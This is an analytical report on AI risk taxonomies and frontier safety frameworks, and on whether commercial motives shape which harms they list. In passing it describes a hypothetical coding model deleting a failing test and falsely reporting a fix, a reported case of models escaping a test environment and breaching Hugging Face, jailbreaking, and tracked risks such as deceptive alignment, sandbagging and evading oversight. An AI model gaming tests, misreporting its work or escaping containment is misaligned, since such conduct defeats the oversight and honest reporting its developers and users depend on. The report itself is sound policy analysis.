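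Every grade except "Excellent" depends on a comparison with small, openly available models. MLCommons takes the two safest models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (a measure of size) and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. If the reference model fails on 120 prompts, or 1 per cent, a chatbot gets "Very Good" for 13 to 60 failures, "Good" for 61 to 179, "Fair" for 180 to 359, and "Poor" for 360 or more. "Excellent" allows at most 12 failures, whatever the reference score. A chatbot that refused every request could earn it, because the benchmark doesn't check whether answers are useful.

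MLCommons keeps the exact combination of judging models secret. If developers had it, they could put it in front of their own chatbot as a guardrail, block everything it flagged, and get a perfect score. The judge and the guardrail are the same kind of software, so a filter can at least try to block any hazard that AILuminate can grade automatically.

### Three harms that a filter would have to catch

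Suppose an employer asks a chatbot which job applicants to interview. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and harms* warns that such tools may systematically discriminate. The chatbot recommends 60 of 100 applicants with men's names and 45 of 100 with women's names, although the two sets of CVs are otherwise identical. Each reply gives a polite reason, such as stronger experience, and a filter passes all 200. Only a comparison between the two groups reveals the bias. The filter would catch a reply that called women unfit for the job, since both Llama Guard and AILuminate would treat that as hate.

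A user might talk to a chatbot every evening and gradually stop seeing friends, even if each reply is kind and sensible. The harm comes from how often the user returns and what the user gives up, and the filter records neither. Even a manipulative reply such as "you don't need anyone but me" probably matches none of the twelve hazards.

A model that conceals its aims is even harder to detect. A coding model that has learned to pursue high test scores rather than working software might delete a failing test and report that it has fixed the bug. That report would read exactly like an honest one, so a checker would need the log of what the model did, and even the log might not show why it deleted the test. Even if the model wrote openly that it was deceiving its developers, a filter would have no category for that statement.

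### The omissions and the reasons given

MLCommons excludes bias because, it says, detecting bias requires a longer context or repeated interactions. This is only partly right. The hiring test does need many exchanges, but each can be short and separate. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pilot that works this way, in which software compares the tone of replies to pairs of prompts that differ only in gender. In their paper's self-assessment, they concede that unconnected prompts "lack a capacity for detecting distributional harms", meaning harms that appear only across a group, and list linked prompts as a remedy not yet adopted.

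*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of safety tests released a month before AILuminate, already covered discrimination, using a question set called BBQ. Percy Liang of Stanford, who co-wrote it, is also one of the three chairs of the MLCommons effort. A BBQ question describes a short scene involving, say, a Muslim and a Hindu, and asks which of them probably committed a crime. Vidgen and colleagues knew of BBQ but disliked multiple-choice tests, because people rarely use chatbots that way and because changing the order of the options can change the answers. These are fair objections to BBQ, but they don't show that bias can't be tested.

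Ghosh and colleagues put environmental impact among the "untestable" hazards. Sending prompts to a chatbot can't test for it, but MLCommons apparently considers electricity use measurable, since it has a separate working group on power within the same family of projects as its hardware speed tests.

Vidgen and colleagues give no specific reason for leaving out misalignment. They mention "rogue AI agents" as an existential threat in their introduction but don't return to the subject. The most likely explanation is the one that Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, gave at AILuminate's launch. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), he said that AILuminate was about product safety, meaning hazards from users or to users, and called this "Near-term, practical, business value oriented". The consortium chose this scope itself, and it doesn't exclude dependence on a chatbot,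 which is plainly a hazard to users.

### Newer tests and official use

Most of the newer work applies the same twelve hazards in more settings. A draft security benchmark measures how much less safe a chatbot becomes when users try to jailbreak it (trick it into ignoring its rules). It covers text and images, and MLCommons states that it keeps the existing hazard list. The main safety benchmark still tests one exchange at a time, but a separate group is developing a reliability standard for agents, which could eventually cover behavior that can't be seen in any single reply.

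No government appears to have made the list compulsory. Singapore comes closest to adopting it, because the AI Verify Foundation, which a Singaporean government agency owns, helped develop AILuminate. India's technology trade association, Nasscom, is a partner. The OECD's catalogue of tools includes an entry for *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, but this falls far short of adoption. MLCommons itself says that neither NIST's risk management framework nor its companion document on generative AI refers to the benchmark.

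Akka, which sells tools for building AI agents, includes the hazards in its testing software, and its *Hazard reference* matches some of them to OWASP's entries. Customers write rules for their agents and tag them with the hazards they cover. According to Akka's *Rules and hazards*, failures of a rule with no hazard tag count towards the total but do not appear in the summary by hazard. If a company's rule against encouraging dependence had no tag, a reviewer who read only that summary would not learn that the agent had broken it.

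### The case for a narrow list

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a taxonomy needs broad acceptance to be useful, so it must be simple and come with guidance that people can apply. Good evidence supports this. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024. Clear definitions also help graders agree. In v0.5, three people independently labelled 1,320 answers and were unanimous on 85 per cent of them. They would probably have agreed much less often about whether a reply fostered dependence.

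Despite this narrowness, the automatic grading was unreliable. Llama Guard had flagged half of those 1,320 answers as unsafe, but the human graders agreed on only 358 of the 660. They also found 88 unsafe answers among the 660 it had passed. Vidgen and colleagues weighted these results to match the full set of 560,170 answers and estimated the tool's accuracy at 85.6 per cent. Because most answers were safe, a grader that never flagged anything would have scored about 84.7 per cent with the same weighting. AILuminate's group of judges replaced Llama Guard in the official test, and its designers tuned it to miss fewer unsafe answers, accepting more false alarms in return.

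A broader test may not be much harder to grade. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated multi-turn conversations with ten models, using measures that include social isolation and dependence on AI. An automatic judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83 per cent of the cases they reviewed. Llama Guard reached 70 per cent on its 1,320 answers, though the tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison. Because its users are simulated, ImpactBench measures how chatbots behave and not what happens to people, but it does show that researchers can apply a longer list of harms.

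The narrow list is a sound choice for a company that wants to know whether its chatbot will explain how to make a bomb. But people shouldn't treat the grade as a verdict on the whole system, since a chatbot could earn "Excellent" and still rank women below men. Ghosh and colleagues warn against this, yet they designed the overall grade to help non-experts answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of a list of problems that MLCommons' own contributors noticed while building v0.5, any of which could give users "a false sense of safety".

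### Saleable or measurable?

Saleability and measurability are hard to separate here because nearly the same software is used to measure a hazard and to block it. The dates fit the product explanation better than they did for OWASP. OpenAI's filter and Llama Guard both existed before MLCommons published its list, and Meta staff worked on both the guardrail and the benchmark. But Meta gives Llama Guard away, and the MLCommons list isn't a copy of it, since it includes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, which had no category in the first Llama Guard.

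Those three entries also count against the measurement explanation. MLCommons listed them in April 2024, before it had tests for them, and had tests by December. A hazard could be listed without a test as long as the group expected the usual kind of prompt to work. Bias stayed off the list even though a test for it existed. As with OWASP's lists, that omission is also a problem for the broad form of the product explanation. The twelve hazards share a narrower feature, which is that a filter can look for each of them in a single exchange.

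Concern for reputation could produce the same list. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) observes that reputational risk is often a key motive for safety measures where regulation is unsettled. A screenshot of one reply containing any of the twelve hazards would look bad, but a screenshot of a slightly skewed ranking of job applicants would not. The idea that developers left out harms simply to protect themselves fits less well, because the list includes defamation and copyright, over which they can be sued. However, the copyright entry covers only what a chatbot's reply reproduces, not the books and articles the developer used for training.

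Dependence on chatbots may eventually help settle the question. In 2024 MLCommons could reasonably have said that nobody knew how to test for it. OpenAI and the ImpactBench researchers have since built tests, but a filter that reads only one exchange still can't block it. If MLCommons now adds dependence to the list, the lack of tests was probably the obstacle. Continuing to leave it out would give the product explanation some support, although developers who profit from heavy use would have their own reason to omit it.

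## Taxonomies from sellers of audits, governance software and insurance

Auditors can compare a system's decisions across a thousand job applications, whereas a filter checks one exchange at a time. Governance software can record almost any risk, and insurers care about losses that somebody can claim for. If what a company sells shapes the risks it lists, auditors, governance software vendors and insurers should write noticeably different lists.

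### What Eticas publishes and what it keeps private

Eticas sells audits of AI systems and has examined more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, including models that predict reoffending and chatbots that answer citizens' questions for governments. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) sets out the company's current list, version 3.0.0. It has ten categories: bias and fairness, privacy, reliability, governance, security and misuse, environmental impact, transparency, agentic AI, autonomy and agency, and organisational readiness. These divide into 70 active subcategories.

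Each subcategory in Eticas's taxonomy corresponds to a piece of audit work. Eticas splits a risk in two if assessing it takes two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together.

Eticas, which sells bias audits, makes bias its first category and divides it into three sub-groups that require statistics on outcomes, analysis of content, and monitoring over time. OWASP's lists omit discrimination. This difference fits the narrower form of the product explanation, in which authors list what they themselves can sell.

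Anyone may copy the open layer of the taxonomy under a Creative Commons licence. Eticas adds a risk to that layer only once it considers the risk "established", meaning that the definition is stable, Eticas has matched the risk to outside frameworks, and auditors have written down its mechanisms (the concrete ways it shows up). Eight of the ten categories and 32 of the 70 subcategories are established. The other 38 subcategories are "emerging" and stay private. Eticas also keeps the mechanisms, tests and thresholds private for nearly every risk, including established ones. The open layer has grown since version 1.4.0, when Eticas kept all the subcategories private.

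One of the two private categories is autonomy and agency, which covers overreliance, deskilling, automation bias (trusting a machine's answer because a machine gave it) and the loss of meaningful human control. Galdon Clavell and colleagues name these risks in their paper, but the risks lack the permanent web identifiers that public risks have. A regulator or another auditor can attach such an identifier to a finding. The paper explains that the category awaits further validation in practice.

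Eticas added agentic AI as an emerging category in version 1.1 and published it in version 1.2, after it had accumulated framework matches and trial tests. The close matches come from IBM's list and from recent lists written specifically for agents, such as OWASP's. Harms already on other lists therefore get into the open layer more easily, and a harm missing from all of them may not be added for a long time.

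### From a leaked email address to a grade of E

Galdon Clavell and colleagues show the private layer in full for one risk, the leakage of personal data. A model can leak data it memorised in training, or it can reveal to one person what another person typed into its context. The worked example covers the second mechanism, using results for GPT-4-0314, a March 2023 version of GPT-4, on the public benchmark DecodingTrust. The metric is the share of trials in which the model gives out an email address the tester placed in its context.

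The model disclosed the address in 0 per cent of trials when it had no example to imitate, in 51 per cent when the tester first showed it one example of a model giving out personal data, and in 84 per cent when the tester showed it three.

Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5. Here 0 per cent gives severity 1 (trivial or no concern), 51 per cent gives severity 4, and 84 per cent gives severity 5, which starts at 60 per cent. The worst severity determines the grade, from A to E, so the model gets an E. Eticas also labels the problem "systemic" because two of the three checks reached severity 3 or higher.

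Averaging the three rates would give 45 per cent and hide the most useful finding, which is that the model refuses when nobody pushes it but complies after a single example. Grading on the worst result avoids that, but it lets whoever chooses the test conditions strongly influence the grade, since an auditor who ran only the first test would have reported severity 1.

The thresholds matter just as much. For memorised data, severity 5 starts at 30 per cent, because the user had no idea that the data was in the model. A leak rate of 40 per cent would therefore earn an E for memorised data but a better grade for data that a user had typed in. That judgement is defensible, and clients can dispute it because Eticas has published the numbers, which it has not done for most other risks. MLCommons keeps its judging models secret to protect its test, whereas Eticas withholds its full catalogue for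 a commercial reason, because the catalogue "is where accumulated practice compounds". A company that receives a D for reliability cannot easily tell whether its auditor was strict.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues took the disclosure rates from published results rather than from a client's system, and they call the thresholds a first pass. They have completed the full process, from test to grade, in only two categories, privacy and bias.

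### A list shaped by paid work

Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the structure of their taxonomy "a residue of practice, not a neutral partition of the risk space". They write that the best-developed entries are the ones that repeated audits forced them to make testable. They also disclose that Eticas sells audits and owns the private layer. Readers have to infer any commercial influence on the OWASP and MLCommons lists from dates and membership, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the influence on their own list. Clients choose which systems to have audited, so the entry for a harm that no client pays to examine is likely to develop slowly.

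The clearest omission is intellectual property. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their list with the twelve risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI and found that it fully covered seven, partly covered four, and left out only this one. Their list does cover leaks of confidential or proprietary information, but they consider copyright and patent questions to be outside what a system audit can measure. Both what auditors sell and what they can measure would explain this omission, because auditors sell measurement.

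Environmental impact fits this pattern less well. The category is public, but it is not one of the five for which Eticas has defined audit methods. The paper's crosswalk, a table that matches the list's entries to those of other frameworks, shows no match for it in the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 (a management standard for AI), or any other framework the company uses for compliance. Galdon Clavell and colleagues name a method that would work, an analysis of consumption and emissions over a system's lifetime, so Eticas could be listing the category ahead of a future service. Even so, the entry is evidence that a commercial list can include electricity use before the company has a product ready.

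Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to judge. The paper's description of autonomy and agency mentions people who trust a system too much or lose their skills, but not users who become attached to one. One of the 38 private subcategories may cover attachment. If none does, self-protection does not explain well why an auditor would leave it out.

### IBM's groups of risks

IBM sells AI models and watsonx, a family of software that includes tools for governing AI. Its AI Risk Atlas began as a white paper by the company's AI Ethics Board. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks into four groups by where they arise. IBM later added a fifth group for agents, which Golpayegani and colleagues include when they describe the Atlas.

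| Group | Where the risk arises | Example entries |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | In the data used to build a model | Data bias; data poisoning; personal information in data |
| Inference | In what users or attackers send to the model | Prompt injection; jailbreaking; confidential data in a prompt |
| Output | In what the model produces and how people use it | Hallucination; toxic output; over- or under-reliance |
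| Non-technical | In organisations, law and society | Legal accountability; impact on jobs; impact on the environment |
| Agentic | In systems that take actions | Misaligned actions; impact on human dignity |

The non-technical group has eight entries on harm to society. One covers job loss, and another covers carbon emissions and the water used to cool data centres, which is then unavailable for other needs. "Human exploitation" is about people who prepare training data for poor pay, in bad conditions or without adequate health care. Other entries cover cultural diversity, human agency, communities that nobody consulted, and students who plagiarise or skip learning.

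IBM has since extended this part of the Atlas. *AI agents' impact on jobs risk for AI* warns that businesses may prefer agents to people as their trust in agents grows. *Impact on human dignity risk for AI* covers workers who feel worthless because an agent seems to do their job better.

These entries are the strongest evidence so far against the product explanation. No software on the market detects or prevents a clerk's loss of self-worth. The environmental entry is weaker evidence, because a company can buy carbon accounting software. IBM's list is also evidence against the self-protection explanation, because IBM trains models and sells automation, and so contributes to several of the harms it lists.

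Before generative AI became popular, IBM Research had already built free toolkits for fairness, explainability, privacy and resistance to attack, so the tools for those risks came before their entries in the Atlas. For newer risks, Bagehorn and colleagues report that people were identifying problems faster than anyone could measure them. They wanted the Atlas to show where research was lacking, so the lack of a remedy was itself a reason to list a risk.

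IBM also has a commercial reason to want a long list, because it sells record-keeping and a more complete set of headings makes a better product. Customers use the Atlas to start discussing what to govern. They decide which risks apply to a project and plan for those, and they can record the rest as not applicable, which helps to demonstrate that they have a process. IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models* describes the Atlas as a place where watsonx customers can explore the risks and "IBM solutions to help mitigate these risks". Job loss is still a counterexample to the product explanation, because a heading in a register does nothing to prevent it. If a heading counted as a remedy, every risk would be saleable and no list could count as evidence against that explanation.

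Some entries are written from the customer's point of view. People in many countries have a legal right to ask a company to delete their data. The Atlas entry "data privacy rights alignment" treats a person who uses this right as the source of risk, because a request could force an organisation to retrain its model, "which is expensive".

### Which IBM entries have a detector

IBM's tools built on the Atlas treat its entries unequally. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a free system that starts from a customer's plan. A user might write that a hospital wants a chatbot to assess patients' symptoms and offer advice. A language model then picks out the relevant risks, such as confabulation (confident false answers), and the user reviews its choices. For each risk, the system shows related entries in other taxonomies, suitable benchmarks and possible controls.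 The online version had received more than 5,700 visits, and customers had shown strong interest in a trial integration with one of IBM's flagship products.

A control can be a detector, which is software that flags the risk automatically, or a recommended action for people to take. Bagehorn and colleagues give IBM's guardrail, Granite Guardian, as an example of a detector. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the company trained it under the Atlas to flag biased or abusive language, jailbreaking attempts, and hallucinations. Customers can add their own detectors, but Granite Guardian checks text, and prompts and replies don't show that a call centre has laid off half its staff. The product explanation therefore explains which Atlas entries get automatic detection better than it explains which entries exist.

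The list a customer chooses also affects which harms they see. Vejsbjerg and colleagues' system came with nine taxonomies, and users choose one from a menu. IBM reports that the collection, which it now calls AI Atlas Nexus, includes the OWASP and AILuminate lists, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that it has also taken in the Eticas taxonomy. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* shows 556 risks loaded in November 2025. A customer who chooses the Atlas might see job loss among the results, while one who chooses OWASP's list would have to notice a cross-reference to find it.

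Galdon Clavell and colleagues think that the Atlas relies too much on automated detection and too little on processes that need human judgement. They may well be right, since they attribute many real failures to the lack of a required check before launch. But their company sells human judgement and IBM sells detectors, so each has a commercial interest in its own approach.

IBM does name misalignment as a risk. Its May 2025 entry, *Misaligned actions risk for AI*, covers agents that apply learned goals wrongly in new situations, and agents that use "deceptive tactics" and develop a capacity for scheming. It also covers people who use an agent for something it was not meant to do, which this report would call misuse or simple error. IBM's researchers did not add the entry in expectation of a catastrophe. In IBM's *New ethics risks courtesy of AI agents*, Kush Varshney, who co-wrote the Atlas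 paper, described runaway superintelligence as still far away. He worried more about agents that send inappropriate emails or switch machines on and off unexpectedly, which are faults that an ordinary business customer would want to monitor.

### AIUC-1 and the price of an agent's mistakes

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that the company presents the standard as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is an audit report that software companies show to customers as evidence that they protect data.

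AIUC-1 has about fifty controls in six domains. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes what they cover:

- Data and privacy: customer data policies, access controls, and protection against leaks.
- Security: testing against attacks such as prompt injection.
- Safety: outside testing for harmful outputs, with human review of those that get flagged.
- Reliability: testing for hallucinations and for tool calls that nobody authorised.
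- Accountability: named owners, formal approvals, and plans for when the AI fails.
- Society: guardrails against the use of agents in cyberattacks, among other things.

AIUC-1's last domain is much narrower than IBM's entries on society. In Galdon Clavell and colleagues' crosswalk, AIUC-1 has close matches for bias, privacy, reliability and security, but none for environmental impact. Heavy electricity use mostly adds to a company's energy costs and is less likely than discrimination to lead to a lawsuit.

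Both buyers and sellers of software helped write the AIUC-1 standard. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* credits a consortium of more than 100 security chiefs and other security leaders, with technical help from Stanford, MIT, MITRE, Cisco, Google Cloud and the Cloud Security Alliance. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author has joined the consortium, names Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle among the members. Security chiefs naturally think first of attacks and leaks. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is still one small company's commercial initiative.

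AIUC-1 already has some standing, however. BSI, Britain's national standards body, sells certification against it, and *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the result as "credible, independent evidence" for buyers. Eticas puts AIUC-1 in the same compliance group as the EU AI Act, although no legislature has adopted AIUC-1.

Unlike an ordinary certificate, AIUC-1 is backed by insurance, which PowerToFly reports is arranged through Lloyd's of London. The idea is that an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent honestly. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, summarises the case that co-founder Rune Kvist made in an interview after the company raised $40 million. He argued that lack of trust holds back the use of agents because a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. Neely concludes that "the premium becomes the audit", since an underwriter who puts a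 price on jailbreaks, hallucinations and data leaks gives companies a reason to prevent them.

Suppose one insured agent in a thousand causes a $1 million claim each year. The insurer needs $1,000 per agent each year to cover claims, before its costs and profit. If certified agents fail half as often, the insurer can charge $500 less for each, and a customer can weigh that saving against the cost of the controls. Agents have little claims history, so the insurer must rely on tests to guess how often they will fail. Resilient Cyber reports that AIUC-1 requires outside testing every quarter.

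The incentive weakens for the largest accidents because every liability policy has a limit. If this policy's limit is $10 million, a $200 million accident costs the insurer no more than a $10 million one, and the premium gives nobody an extra reason to prevent the larger accident. The incentive also depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself pays. If other firms at Lloyd's bear most of the loss, AIUC's position is closer to that of any certifier, which earns fees when customers pass.

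### What an insurer can underwrite

To write a liability policy, an insurer needs a claimant, an amount of money, and some way to estimate how often claims will occur. It also needs claims to be largely independent of each other, because it uses premiums from customers without claims that year to pay the claims of others.

A leak of customer records, false advice from an airline's chatbot, and a payment by an AI agent to the wrong supplier all meet these conditions fairly well. Discrimination in hiring is insurable in principle because rejected applicants can sue, but a biased tool might reject thousands of people before anyone notices, and they could all claim together.

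Small cases of misalignment are insurable too, even if no policy uses the word. When an agent deletes a customer's database and lies about it, the insurer pays for the database, whatever goal the agent was pursuing. Large cases are not insurable, because many companies' agents run on the same few models and one fault could bring claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week. A serious loss of control could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry is able to pay for.

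Emotional dependence is borderline. A family can sue after a death but has to prove that the chatbot caused it, and insurers have few past cases to help them set a price. Job losses fail the first condition, because a worker whose employer lawfully replaces her with an AI agent usually has nobody to claim against. The same goes for a town whose water supply shrinks a little with each new data centre.

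### Insurers' exclusions for AI

While AIUC was selling cover for agents, many other insurers were withdrawing it. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that "ISO exclusions" for AI are spreading through commercial general liability insurance, the standard policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages property. An exclusion is a clause that lists something the policy will not pay for. ISO here is the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, not the body that publishes ISO/IEC 42001.

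Insurers have reason to worry about policies without such a clause. Rosanes (2026) points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that conventional policies "were never built for AI agents", and that disputes over what they cover may already be forming. If a policy does not mention AI, the insurer may still have to pay for what an agent does, even though it did not price in that risk. In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, Snape (2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that insurers may also underwrite and price transactions differently when agents make them on their own, because human checks lose their effect.

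In October 2026 Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, emerged with $10 million in funding to help companies with the risks of deploying AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026). The next month Cowbell announced a separate policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026).

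Insurance exclusions reverse the idea that companies list the risks their products address, because an exclusion names a risk the insurer won't cover. Another company can then sell cover for that risk, so naming it helps create a market. But insurers exclude only losses that somebody might otherwise claim for. They have no need to exclude lost jobs or shrinking water supplies, so those harms are likely to be missing from both the coverage and the exclusions.

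## Risk lists in the safety frameworks of leading AI developers

Some AI accidents would be too large for any insurer to cover. Leading developers address these in frontier safety frameworks, where each developer names the severe risks it tracks and explains what it will do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

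These frameworks are the hardest test of the explanation that vendors list only risks with a saleable remedy. Nobody sells the training that keeps a model pursuing the right goals as a separate product, so if the explanation is right, misalignment should be missing from the frameworks.

### From a tracked risk to a promised response

A framework links each risk to a capability threshold, a test and a promised response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists cyberattacks as one such risk. A model has "High" capability if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It has "Critical" capability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may get around the refusals.

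OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and also during development if the model has Critical capability. In April 2025 it had not yet worked out what the Critical safeguards should be, so it promised that if a model reached that level, it would halt further development until it had.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Some of the company's models had also recently escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to both events. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned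 training run on hold and stopped many Astra jobs until they met stricter security rules, while other Astra training continued under those rules. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

The threshold clearly had consequences. But OpenAI was still designing the safeguards when it already had a model that needed them, and its leadership, advised by an internal group, decides whether safeguards are good enough.

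Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that a model is less likely to pass that level between two rounds of tests. Anthropic used to specify in advance which controls each level of capability would need, but found this too rigid. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve policies, including Meta's and Microsoft's but not xAI's.

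### The risks on three current lists

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, from July 2026, and Google DeepMind's is version 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it, but no replacement seems to have appeared since.

| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
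|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked, with two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Tracked | No separate entry |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | No entry |
| Manipulation of people | No entry | Tracked, as "exploratory" | No entry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Misalignment | Under research, with some safeguards already required | Tracked, with a threshold below the critical level | Tracked |

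"Under research" refers to OpenAI's research categories, which are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to develop tests for these capabilities but has not set High and Critical thresholds for them, as it has for the tracked risks.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber entry, which is surprising because cyberattacks probably have the largest market for protection of any risk in the table. The product explanation would predict that a vendor lists them before misalignment, but Anthropic lists misalignment and omits cyberattacks. The company does work on the risk, however. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) recounts how a US export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to a new model in June 2026. Officials feared that a jailbreak could unlock the model's hacking abilities, which Anthropic disputed.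 After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic published a separate framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk. The company removed it in version 2, on 15 April 2025, saying that many of the problems involved need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion does not meet the criteria for inclusion. OpenAI pointed instead to its ban on using its products for political manipulation, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for content provenance (technical labels that show where an image or video came from). Such labels do little to protect someone a chatbot persuades in a private conversation.

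Version 2 also introduced the five criteria. A risk needs a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Tests must be able to measure the capability behind the risk. The outcome must be one that people couldn't have produced with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must either be immediate or have no feasible remedy. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails. It may well be the last, because propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it.

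Google DeepMind made the opposite change five months later, adding harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Harmful manipulation was among the changes that SiliconANGLE (2025) reported as "new risk categories" on the day version 3.0 came out. A model meets the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result.

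Google DeepMind calls research on manipulation risk nascent and accepts that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. Under OpenAI's criteria, those would be reasons to leave manipulation off the list. Google DeepMind still tracks the risk, but for those reasons avoids very costly security for the model's weights. The two companies sell similar chatbots and made opposite decisions in the same year because they drew the boundaries of their frameworks differently. The market for remedies can't explain the difference, since it was the same for both, and neither can the difficulty of measurement.

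Manipulation has since returned to an OpenAI list. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Manipulation is thus on the list OpenAI wrote with regulators in mind, but not on the Preparedness Framework's list, which OpenAI uses to define the most serious risks for itself. The new legal requirements are the most likely reason it returned, which supports the political explanation.

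### Misalignment and self-improvement

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all list misalignment in some form, so the claim that vendors list misuse and omit misalignment is false for them. They are only three of METR's twelve developers, however, and may not be typical.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company downgraded this to a checkpoint that leads to more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered required stronger safeguards. At the same time it added a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because it was concerned that progress could become too fast for people to evaluate new models.

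For a time, Anthropic tied its main commitment on misalignment to that research threshold. Once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research work, the lower of the threshold's two levels, the company had to explain the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and how it had reduced them. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this level, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

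Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and gave misaligned AI its own entry. The entry covers systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the entry to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

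In April 2025, OpenAI split up the model autonomy category from its first framework. It kept AI self-improvement on the tracked list because a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to follow and impossible to reverse. It moved autonomous replication and long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction) to the research categories, on the grounds that nobody had yet worked out the threats in enough detail. Two other research categories, sandbagging (performing differently on a test than in real use) and undermining safeguards, deal with deception.

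A critical reading, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that cyber is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI links the two because a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get past the sandboxes and monitors that contain it. The Hugging Face breach showed that this concern was reasonable, and that listing the risk had not been enough to prevent it.

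Google DeepMind's framework has steadily given misalignment more prominence. According to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the February 2025 version dealt with deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. Misalignment was then an "exploratory" domain until April 2026, when the company merged it with machine learning research and gave it a threshold. A model reaches this threshold when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

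### Firmer promises for misuse

The developers treat misuse and misalignment less equally in the responses they promise. For a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, Anthropic commits to specific protections, including filters on the model's inputs and outputs, checks on trusted users, and rewards for people who find jailbreaks. For misaligned AI, Anthropic itself plans to describe in regular reports the model's abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring, and the overall risk. It promises more only at the automated research threshold, where it plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work inside the company.

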